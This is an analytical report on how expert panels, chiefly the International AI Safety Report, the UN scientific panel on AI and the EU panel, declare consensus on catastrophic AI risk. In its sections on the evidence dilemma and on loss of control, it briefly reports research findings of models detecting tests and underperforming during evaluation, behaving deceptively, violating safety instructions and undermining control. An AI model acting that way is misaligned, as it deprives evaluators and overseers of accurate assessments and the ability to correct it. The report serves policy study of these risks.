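# How expert bodies should declare consensus on catastrophic AI risk, and who should take part

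## What it means to declare expert consensus

Expert consensus is general agreement on a claim among the people qualified to judge it. Outsiders usually learn of it when a body of experts, typically an academy or a government-appointed panel, publishes a statement of what its members accept or what a whole field accepts. Such bodies have reported for decades on climate, medicines and food additives. Governments now want similar reports on artificial intelligence, including on whether it could cause a catastrophe, and have backed two international efforts to produce them: the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations.

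Experts find it harder to say what is settled about AI than about older subjects such as the safety of a sweetener, because AI systems improve from month to month while a sweetener's chemistry stays the same. They also depend on AI developers for much of the evidence.

### Agreement in a field, agreement in a panel, and the announcement

People use "consensus" to mean agreement across a field, agreement within one panel, or the public announcement of either. Any of these can exist without the others.

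Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time, meaning evidence produced by transparent, replicable and sound methods. A head count can therefore show that experts agree, but not that their agreement rests on such evidence. If most researchers believe something because their teachers did, or because their employers would like it to be true, their agreement is not scientific consensus in Bommasani's sense. An outsider can sometimes measure a field's agreement without asking a panel. The historian Naomi Oreskes reviewed the abstracts of 928 scientific articles published between 1993 and 2003 and found none that explicitly disagreed that humans were causing global warming.

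Agreement within a panel of perhaps twenty or a hundred people may reflect the views of the field, but it may also reflect how the members were chosen or how tired they were by the end of drafting. A panel can also make the field look more divided than it is. For example, an official who wants balance can seat equal numbers from two camps when nearly everyone in the field belongs to one of them.

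A declaration of consensus is a statement that particular people make at a particular time. They may say that they agree among themselves or that scientists in general agree, and they can be wrong about either. The members' honest assent is enough to support "we agree". But "scientists agree" is also a claim about people outside the group, and the members' own votes are poor evidence for it. A survey of scientists, or a count of papers like the one Oreskes made, would be better.

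Expert reports often do not declare consensus. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the latest International AI Safety Report with guidance from over 100 experts, but they state in a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. A reader who quotes a sentence from it as something 100 experts agreed on has misread it. Bommasani classes the series as evidence synthesis, which means gathering and sorting research findings, and distinguishes this from consensus formation, in which experts work out what they jointly accept. He argued that AI policy had no real mechanism for forming consensus, but he wrote before the UN set up its panel, and he had a reason to stress the gap because he was proposing that a large AI conference fill it.

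Consensus does not require unanimity. Dissent is disagreement with the majority finding by a qualified person, inside or outside the panel, and some will remain after almost any agreement worth declaring. According to the summary in Vallverdú (2005), *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, the philosopher Ernan McMullin held that a scientific controversy exists only when substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides. By that standard, a single laureate who disagrees with the rest of a field is a dissenter but does not create a controversy, while an even split in the field does. The standard is less helpful in cases between these, where much depends on who counts as part of the community. Vallverdú objects that disputes about science now often start outside science, with campaigners or patients, and involve far more people than McMullin's definition allows for.

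### How a dispute ends

Closure is the point at which people treat a dispute as over, whether or not the evidence has settled it. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Scientific controversies* (1987), a volume edited by Engelhardt and Caplan. In its opening chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp treats closure as an outcome, whatever process produces it. He complains that the ordinary word covers both disputes that ended in a final answer and disputes that merely stopped.

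McMullin's chapter in the same volume separates the ways a dispute can end. In Vallverdú's summary, a dispute ends in *resolution* when evidence and argument settle it. It ends in *closure*, in McMullin's narrow sense, when something else settles it, such as a new law or an ethical decision. It ends in *abandonment* when the people involved stop pursuing it, often because they have died. Engelhardt uses "closure" for all of these endings, and most later writers have followed him. The broad usage is convenient, but readers can't infer from the word alone who was right.

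The way experts resolve a dispute can look untidy up close. In one geological dispute, which historians can follow day by day in places, about a dozen leading geologists moved from a wide range of interpretations to a shared one as the evidence changed. Neither of the original sides had simply won. A couple of marginal figures held out, and they also disagreed with each other.

Vallverdú illustrates closure by other means with saccharin, the first synthetic sweetener. European governments that had banned saccharin allowed its sale again during both world wars, when sugar ran short, and banned it again between the wars. The sugar supply explains that timing much better than toxicology does. In the United States, Theodore Roosevelt, who took saccharin daily on medical advice, dismissed the objections of the government scientist Harvey Wiley in 1907 by saying, "Anybody who says saccharin is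 injurious to health is an idiot." Roosevelt may well have been right, but his ruling was not evidence that saccharin was safe.

Beauchamp divides the endings of controversies more finely than McMullin does. The table lists Beauchamp's five kinds, as Vallverdú describes them. The last column is this report's inference about what each would mean for someone who was not there.

| Kind of closure | What ends the dispute | What an outsider may infer about the claim |
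|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Evidence and reasoning that settle the question | Good reason to accept it |
| Consensus | The parties accept that the results so far are enough, without a decisive argument | Some reason to accept it, as strong as those results |
| Procedure | The parties complete steps that they designed in advance to end the matter | Nothing, unless the steps tested the claim |
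| Natural death | Researchers move on to other problems | Nothing |
| Negotiation | The parties strike a bargain that suits their interests | Nothing |

Only settling a dispute by argument shows that a claim is true, in so far as anything can, and Vallverdú warns that even then general agreement can hide unsolved problems of method and instruments. Expert panels will mostly fall in the consensus row, because their members seldom have a conclusive argument and instead judge that the results suffice. This is respectable, but the value of their consensus then depends on whether the results were really what persuaded them.

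Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a scientific dispute ended through argument or through the use of professional power. Martin and Richards (1995), in a survey of how social scientists study controversies, give several accounts of the dispute over vitamin C and cancer. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, claimed that ten grams or more of the vitamin a day could control or palliate cancer. Cancer specialists at the Mayo Clinic ran two randomised trials, in 1979 and 1985, and both were negative. On the orthodox account, the trials refuted the claim, and the dispute ended through argument. On the account Martin and Richards prefer, the Mayo researchers designed the trials around their own idea of how a cancer drug should work, so they never disproved Pauling and Cameron's specific claim. On this account, the medical profession ended the dispute by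 refusing Pauling a platform and blocking further trials.

That second reading is contested, and two negative randomised trials are serious evidence. But the public record looks much the same on either reading, with two trials and then no more. Choosing between them requires finding out whether anybody answered the objection about the design. The vitamin C case is a warning to panels that the critics' silence is not an adequate test of whether a debate is over.

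A dispute can also continue after its factual questions are settled. Martin and Richards point out that the long fight over fluoride in drinking water is about tooth decay and health hazards, but also about whether anyone may medicate a whole population through its water supply. Complete agreement among dentists would not settle that last question.

### Why outsiders rely on a declaration, and what a false one costs

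Nobody checks most of what they believe about medicines or bridges. A minister deciding whether to license a drug could rarely evaluate the trials herself, even if she had time to read them, and most voters are in a worse position. So they ask what experts who can evaluate the evidence have concluded, and take broad agreement among them as a sign that the conclusion is sound. This is reasonable as long as the experts based their views on the evidence and could have dissented without being penalized.

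Agreement among agencies is weaker evidence when they copied one another. In 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration banned the sweetener cyclamate after research linked a by-product of its digestion to tumours in male rats. Vallverdú recounts that three days later the authorities in Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow, with no experiments of their own. He calls this mimetic closure. Anyone counting agencies would have seen agreement spread across countries, even though there was no new evidence.

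A false declaration does more harm than an ordinary expert mistake because the people who act on it are the least able to spot the error. Governments base rules on it. Funders lose interest in a question that looks answered, and if Martin and Richards are right about vitamin C, a premature verdict deprived patients of the trials that could have corrected it. When such an error is discovered, it probably damages trust in sound declarations too. That trust was already conditional. Martin and Richards observed three decades ago that the public knew experts could disagree and that money or professional interest might influence their advice.

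The opposite mistake is to report an open dispute when the field has largely agreed. Action against smoking probably came too late for this reason, some time after researchers had stopped disagreeing about the main point. Opponents of a policy can use the lack of a declared consensus to argue against it, so a panel that stays silent out of caution favors their side.

### Catastrophic AI risk and the evidence dilemma

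Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. For example, AI might help a malicious user make a biological weapon, or a system might operate outside anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues assess both possibilities, along with fraud, unreliable outputs and effects on jobs. A finding about "AI risk" in general, whether alarming or reassuring, may therefore have no bearing on catastrophic risk.

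No AI catastrophe of this size has happened, so nobody can estimate how often one will happen by counting past cases, as an insurer counts house fires. The technology changes between reports. Developers also hold much of the evidence, including what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models scored on internal tests.

Bengio and colleagues say this presents governments with an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. A government that acts early has to rely on weak evidence and may entrench measures that fail or do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to those risks.

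Both sides of this dilemma have real examples. Some regulators decided which models need risk management by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers then found that they could also improve performance by letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, and a threshold based on training may miss that improvement. On the other side, several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that these would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The tests fell far short of showing that the models would, but the companies released them with additional safeguards instead of waiting for stronger evidence.

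Waiting does not reliably improve the evidence, which makes patience harder to recommend. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, and that in some experiments models have performed below their ability during evaluation. A model that passes a safety test may therefore be safe, or it may have detected the test and behaved differently. Independent researchers also cannot easily repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

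A government can require safeguards while experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In Vallverdú's account, the sociologist Allan Mazur regards a public controversy over science as closed once the authorities have settled on a political position, even if scientists still disagree. This should take some pressure off a panel, whose members can report that a question is open without advising inaction. They also have less excuse for declaring agreement because a policy seems to need it.

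A panel must first choose the claims it will judge, and then the people who will judge them. It has to collect the members' judgments without creating false agreement, and decide what part the public will have. Then it must decide for each claim whether the debate is ready to close, and write a statement that makes clear to outsiders how confident the members are and where some of them dissent.

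## The bodies that report on AI risk and their rules

Governments have set up three expert bodies that report or advise on catastrophic AI risk: the International AI Safety Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at the United Nations, and the European Union's scientific panel of independent experts. Researchers also write open statements and collect signatures outside any official body. "Experts agree" means something different in each case, depending on who chose the experts, who settled the wording and what participants could do if they disagreed.

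| | Who chooses the participants | Who settles the wording | What someone who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair appoints the writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The chair | Advisers may have the report note their view |
| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | The 40 members | Rely on a general disclaimer |
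| EU panel | The European Commission | The members, under rules that must provide for voting | Vote against |
| Signed statement | The organisers | The drafters | Not sign |

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report. Under the rules, published in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024), the chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, decides what the report will cover, and has the final say on its content, down to individual phrases.

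Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to the summit nominates a member, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The members meet at least twice while a report is being prepared and comment on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to get them to agree, and if that fails, Bengio decides.

The organisers must then show the advisers a near-final draft and offer any who still disagree a footnote or an appendix. This safeguard means the chair can overrule an adviser but is not supposed to keep the disagreement out of print. The writers do most of the work on the evidence and the chair can overrule them too, but the rules do not give them this option.

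The writers also have a duty to state where experts agree, and to explain where and why the wider field does not. Agreement among the nominees would not show that the field agrees, since a panel's views can differ from those of its field.

It is hard to tell how often advisers have used their option to have a dissent noted. When the interim edition came out in May 2024, the UK government said the report highlighted areas of "consensus or dissent". The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no appendix for differing views, so any dissent would have to be in the notes or the running text. In their account of the review process, Bengio and colleagues write that the writers and the chair considered reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate", but do not mention the option of a noted dissent.

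The lack of an appendix is weak evidence that the nominees agreed, because some may have let a point go. They also have a reason not to object publicly, since advisers are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

The 2024 rules applied only to the first report, and the drafters wanted them reviewed before any later one. The UK government (2025) confirmed that the January 2025 report followed them. It is less clear which rules the 2026 edition followed. The web page for the rules, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), lists only one change since it was first published, a new list of advisers in July 2025, seven months before the 2026 edition appeared. The organisers may have kept the old rules or revised them without posting the revision there.

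Bengio and colleagues describe the division of power a little differently in 2026. They write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the chair's leadership, while the chair kept ultimate responsibility and the advisers gave "technical feedback only". Under the 2024 rules the chair would clearly win a dispute with the writers over a sentence, but the newer description doesn't settle who would win.

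The secretariat's staff are also close to two of the interested parties. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, and the other five at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collects the advisers' comments and coordinates the edits. AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also reviewed the draft, but they could only try to persuade the writers to change it.

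### How the UN chose its panel

The General Assembly adopted the UN panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people for their expertise, with a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and none could work for the UN.

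More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*, or about 65 for each seat. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, therefore made the most important choice when he cut the applicants to a list of 40. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States, and 19 are women.

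The limit on affiliations stops any one company from dominating, but it does not limit the number of members from the industry as a whole. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

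The American representative objected to the panel itself, calling it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate new technology. Part of this objection does not apply to the panel, which cannot regulate anything and whose mandate excludes policy recommendations. American opposition still matters in practice, because American companies hold much of the evidence the panel would like to see and their government has not committed to helping the panel get it.

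Ukraine's representative supported the creation of the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, alleging that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a country could not vote against one expert alone.

### Rules the members had to write for themselves

The founding resolution contains little about how members should reach conclusions. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, so he knows the talks well, though from one side. He says developing countries wanted governments to have a loose advisory link to the panel and a larger part in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. By his account, the negotiators could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague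 text.

In the UN-backed bodies on climate and biodiversity, an assembly of member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and voting. On the AI panel, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs set them. Oweke points out that the chairs had to invent the procedures while producing a report, with colleagues who mostly met online and were mostly unfamiliar with the UN.

At the vote to appoint the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the British representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. By July 2026 there was little sign that they had done so. On the day the first report came out, the panel's website had menu entries for members, a timeline, an FAQ and resources, but none for rules of procedure. The members' own description of their process covers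 their meetings, which included a three-day plenary in person and more than 60 sessions online, but not how they settled disagreements. It is unclear whether the panel published any rules in the rest of 2026.

Accounts of the secretariat also conflict. Oweke writes that governments did not want to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on several agencies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues write in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the secretariat sits within that office, which has its own policy mandate.

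The staff list in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* supports most of the second account. The head of the office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and his staff handle support, fundraising and communications. The drafting is more separate from the office. Three people from the United Nations University help with it and answer to the panel on substance, and nine rapporteurs come from five other UN bodies. The panel also states that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. So the panel controls the text, but the office runs the administration, apparently against the governments' wishes.

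### What the 40 members agreed to

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The members published their preliminary report on 1 July, and Ressa told reporters that they had written it in about a month and a half. The climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a cycle of reports, according to Oweke. Writing a report in weeks suits a subject that changes monthly, but it leaves little time for outside review.

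The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. In a disclaimer, they describe their report's content as "a broad consensus among its members" and add that they expect no member to endorse every point. Ressa made a stronger claim at the launch, where she called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

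These descriptions don't fit together well. Suppose one member rejects a passage about losing control of AI, and another rejects a passage about jobs. The disclaimer would still be accurate, but neither passage would be part of a minimum that all 40 members agree on.

Which of the two descriptions is right affects whether a reader should expect the report to understate or overstate its members' concern. Ressa argued that when 40 people from different backgrounds have to agree, they move towards the centre and away from the most alarming claims. If each member could block any sentence, then every member is at least as worried as the report suggests. But if some members let through sentences they found exaggerated, the report is more alarming than those members' own views. An outsider cannot tell which happened without knowing how the panel made its decisions. It is safer to rely on the disclaimer,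 because the members published it as part of the report, while Ressa was speaking to the press. According to the disclaimer, the panel as a whole stands behind the report, but any given sentence may lack the support of some members.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The first claim is cautious. It doesn't estimate how likely catastrophe is, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could sign it as readily as someone who put it at one in three.

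They list seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One is the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons. They report that AI is lowering the expertise required, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood. They leave out military uses of AI because the founding resolution excludes them. The list is useful, but it covers weaknesses in the evidence rather than disagreements among the members. Two experts can agree that the evidence on bioweapons is thin and still disagree sharply about how worried to be.

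The UN report and the International AI Safety Report overlap a good deal. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. The UN panel also cites that report and uses its idea of an evidence dilemma. None of this is improper, and some overlap is probably unavoidable in a small field. But agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between fully separate groups would be.

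### Objections to the UN report

A week after the launch, Tucker and colleagues, who work on AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the panel had not shown it was independent of either industry or governments. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea.

Part of Tucker and colleagues' case is about money and interests. The panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth) but gave no amounts or conditions. It also published no declarations of interest for individual members. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. The panel had already partly addressed the concern about interests in its FAQ, which requires members to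 disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but outsiders cannot check disclosures they cannot read. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

They are also unsure whether governments filter the panel's findings, as they do with the climate panel's summary for policymakers. This worry looks weaker, because the panel's members claim full discretion over their report's content and their FAQ rules out UN approval.

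Their complaint about disagreement is harder to answer. They argue that a panel with a mandate to document disagreements gave readers a smoothed-over consensus and a line about members not endorsing everything. They misquote that line slightly, but their point does not depend on the exact words. They would expect 40 people from many disciplines to disagree, and would like to see the disagreements in print. They ask the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, how it handles minority positions, and records of its deliberations.

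Tucker and colleagues also say the panel treats evidence inconsistently. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on figures from developers, or from groups close to them, for its claims about what AI can do. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to explain how it corrects for this. The request seems fair, although the panel could not simply leave such figures out, because there are often no others for the most advanced systems.

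The critics are less convincing when they argue that the panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk at the expense of existing harms. The executive summary has one paragraph on catastrophic outcomes, including loss of control, and much more on unequal access, jobs, children, languages and disinformation. Their question about how the panel chose and ranked its topics is stronger, because the members do not explain this in their account of the process.

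Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's basic definition of AI. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In Salvaggio's view, this wording continues a trend since 2019 of leaving designers and developers out of official definitions. He argues that the panel, apparently trying to be neutral, engaged in the politics that its mandate was meant to avoid. He grants that elsewhere in the report the members trace harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. His example suggests that 40 people may find a sentence easy to accept because it avoids the question of who is responsible.

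### The European Union's panel

The EU panel has a closer link to enforcement. Its experts advise the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, and they can alert the office to serious risks. The Commission established the panel in March 2025 with a regulation, *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025).

That regulation settles more in advance than the UN resolution does. The members adopt their rules of procedure by simple majority, and the rules must cover voting. But the secretariat must first propose and agree to the rules, so its staff can block a procedure that most of the experts want. The European Commission also requires the rules to provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. This saves time on routine business but would be a poor way to adopt a finding about catastrophic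 risk, because a member who was busy or unsure would count as agreeing.

The panel is still new. It held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### Signed statements

For an open statement, someone writes a text and researchers choose whether to sign it, without formal deliberation among them. The best-known example on AI is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including Bengio, his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures made it difficult to dismiss the worry as a fringe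 view, but did not show what share of the field held it or how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, organised a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. Ending the ban would therefore depend partly on someone declaring a consensus, but the short text did not name anyone to do so.

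About 400 scientists from 34 countries signed a more specific letter on 13 October 2026. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, relays a Reuters story on its contents. The signatories want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious security incidents. They also want developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They argue that voluntary promises by the companies are not enough.

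Signatures have an advantage over a panel report because each signatory has publicly accepted the whole text, whereas under the UN disclaimer no panel member has to. The letter is therefore good evidence of what its 400 signatories think. Others may not have signed because they disagreed, lacked time, had an employer who disapproved, or never received the letter, so it is poor evidence of their views.

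Yann LeCun is an exception, because his reasons for not signing became public. According to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the recent security incidents point mainly to engineering mistakes and not to an existential risk from AI. The letter doesn't mention this argument. Under the rules of the International AI Safety Report, an adviser with the same view could have put it in a footnote.

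Bengio signed this letter while co-chairing a UN panel that may not recommend policy. He has a good defence, since panel members serve in a personal capacity and keep their right to speak as citizens. He also told reporters at the July launch that policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Readers who know the chair's policy views may still find it harder to separate the panel's findings from those views, so a chair who wants to sign such letters has some reason to publish the panel's methods.

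### Other designs

Before the UN settled on 40 independent experts, three Oxford-affiliated researchers suggested giving governments a formal vote (Morse, Trager and Lall, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). Their detailed text, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposes a council of 40 member states, a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, and four working groups of about the same size. The experts would assess the evidence. The council could then amend the report and would approve it by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority.

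If all 40 states voted, 27 could approve a report over the objections of the other 13. No single government could block it, as one can when approval requires everyone's consent, and governments that had voted for a report would find it harder to ignore. But governments could also change the scientists' wording, and readers couldn't tell from a two-thirds vote among states how many scientists accepted the result. The General Assembly instead gave states no vote on the text, so it has to rely on the panel's own account of how far its members agree.

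Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, argued for two separate bodies. The present arrangement somewhat resembles this. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 safety report to risks from the most capable systems, dropping subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. This division lets a small group examine catastrophic risk in depth while a more representative one considers AI's effects on the whole world. The two groups could also act as a check on each other if they had different leaders and reviewed the same evidence separately, but Bengio heads both, which reduces this benefit.

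Bommasani wants NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, to organise the search for scientific consensus on questions that matter to policy, starting with small trials that borrow from the climate panel. A conference can reach thousands of researchers, and no government appoints them. It could find out what the field thinks about how AI models behave far more directly than a panel of 40 could. It would be less suitable for assessing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because many of the best judges of that are biologists who do not attend AI conferences.

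## Deciding which claims a panel can settle

A panel needs a claim precise enough for its members to accept or reject. "AI poses a catastrophic risk" is too vague, partly because "risk" has several meanings. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists, among others, the cause of an unwanted event, the probability of the event, and its expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Two members with the same views about AI could therefore vote differently, one for the sentence because she can describe a way for AI to cause a catastrophe, and the other against it because he thinks the chance is tiny.

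The sentence also doesn't specify which AI systems it covers, over what period, or with what safeguards. A panel can do better by splitting it into claims that need different kinds of evidence. The table gives three examples, along with the value judgment people often attach to them.

| Claim | What could settle it | Do experts have special authority? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) AI agents have violated safety instructions in documented cases | One well-documented case | Yes, but outsiders with the records could check their work |
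| (b) No known method guarantees control of more capable agents | A thorough search supports it; one working method refutes it | Yes, more than on the other claims |
| (c) The probability of catastrophe by a given date exceeds a given figure | Probably nothing before the date; better models and evidence can narrow the range | Limited |
| Value judgment: the risk deserves priority | Public debate and political decision | No, though they can supply relevant facts |

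A panel that only reviewed past incidents would probably not address most of the dispute about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, it traced about 40% of the underlying disagreements to beliefs about causes, such as whether people could recover from a failure of control. Forecasts accounted for 26%, current facts for 19% and values for 11%. The exact shares mean little, because podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts.

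### Whether agents have violated safety instructions

To establish that agents have violated safety instructions, a panel would need to see the instructions, logs of what the agents did, and enough of the set-up to rule out simple explanations, such as the agents never having received the instructions. Experts are better at judging this evidence than most people. The main obstacle is access, because developers hold the logs.

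This claim is easier to agree on because it leaves open why the agent disregarded the instruction. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 recent studies of properties that could lead to a loss of control. Several research groups had shown models behaving deceptively, but it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts. An agent that disregards an instruction has violated it under either explanation. LeCun, who blames the recent security incidents mainly on engineering mistakes, could therefore vote for this claim too.

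Three members of Uuk and colleagues' team separately rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered all of it, and would hold up outside the experiment. No study scored high on the last criterion. Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They use this phrase to grade the strength and direction of the evidence, and they stress that it doesn't mean the risk is unlikely. Their studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, and they warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly.

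*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a similar distinction. It finds that current systems have used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, but that these abilities are not yet enough for a loss of control.

### Whether any known method guarantees control

Whether any proposed method can keep an AI system under control is a question about the state of a research field, so experts have a clear advantage. An outsider would struggle to find all the methods, or to spot a hidden assumption in a supposed proof. If no method works, a panel can support that conclusion by showing where each one falls short. Uuk and colleagues point out that developers could keep a system under control either by building it to reliably pursue the goals they intend or by containing it if it does not, so the panel has to examine both approaches.

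The panel also has to define loss of control. Uuk and colleagues count control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts it as lost only when systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. A shutdown mechanism that always worked on an unpredictable system would refute a claim of loss of control under the Singapore definition, but not under Uuk and colleagues' definition.

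"Guarantees" is even harder to define. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied, argues that guaranteeing permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. By that standard the claim is almost certainly true, but few other technologies would meet the standard either. LeCun could accept the claim and still expect developers to manage the danger through gradual improvement and countermeasures. A panel would tell readers more if it used a lower standard and said, for instance, that no known method would keep serious failures below an agreed rate.

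Some existing statements combine claims that need different kinds of evidence. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes at length a 2024 statement by scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings. The scientists wrote that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control AI that surpasses human intelligence, and that experts agree such AI is likely within the coming decades. A review of control methods could support the first claim. The second combines a forecast with a claim about what experts believe, and would need a survey.

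### Whether the probability exceeds a given figure

A panel that defined "catastrophe" could vote on whether AI has more than a 5% chance of causing one by 2040. Published estimates often omit such details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an advocacy paper, cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The paper gives no date for this outcome, and the survey answers assumed that AI would come to outperform humans at all tasks.

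The same paper cites two estimates. Bengio puts the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. The estimates may refer to different events, so a panel can't count them as votes for one claim, even though the figures look similar.

A claim is easier for a panel to settle if it specifies a period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, over multiple rounds, about the next five years. An expert who expected the danger in fifteen years could therefore give a low rating without believing that AI is safe.

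Nuclear engineers have also had to estimate the risk of accidents they have rarely or never seen. In a landmark 1975 American study, they broke a reactor accident down into component failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method transfers poorly to AI because engineers must list in advance most of the ways a system can fail, which they cannot do for a general-purpose system in an open-ended setting. The EU's code of practice requires developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no agreement on what those are.

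Gathering better evidence may be dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that empirical work on whether AI could cause extinction typically requires building powerful AI, which would increase the danger if it is real.

Even 2040 might arrive without settling whose estimate was right, since a member who had said 10% could still have been right if no catastrophe had happened. Experts have never been able to check estimates of this kind against a series of outcomes, so they have little authority on the overall figure. They know more about some of its components, such as whether a particular safeguard would stop a particular attack. A panel can still publish its members' estimates and how widely they vary, as long as it presents them as a finding about what its members believe.

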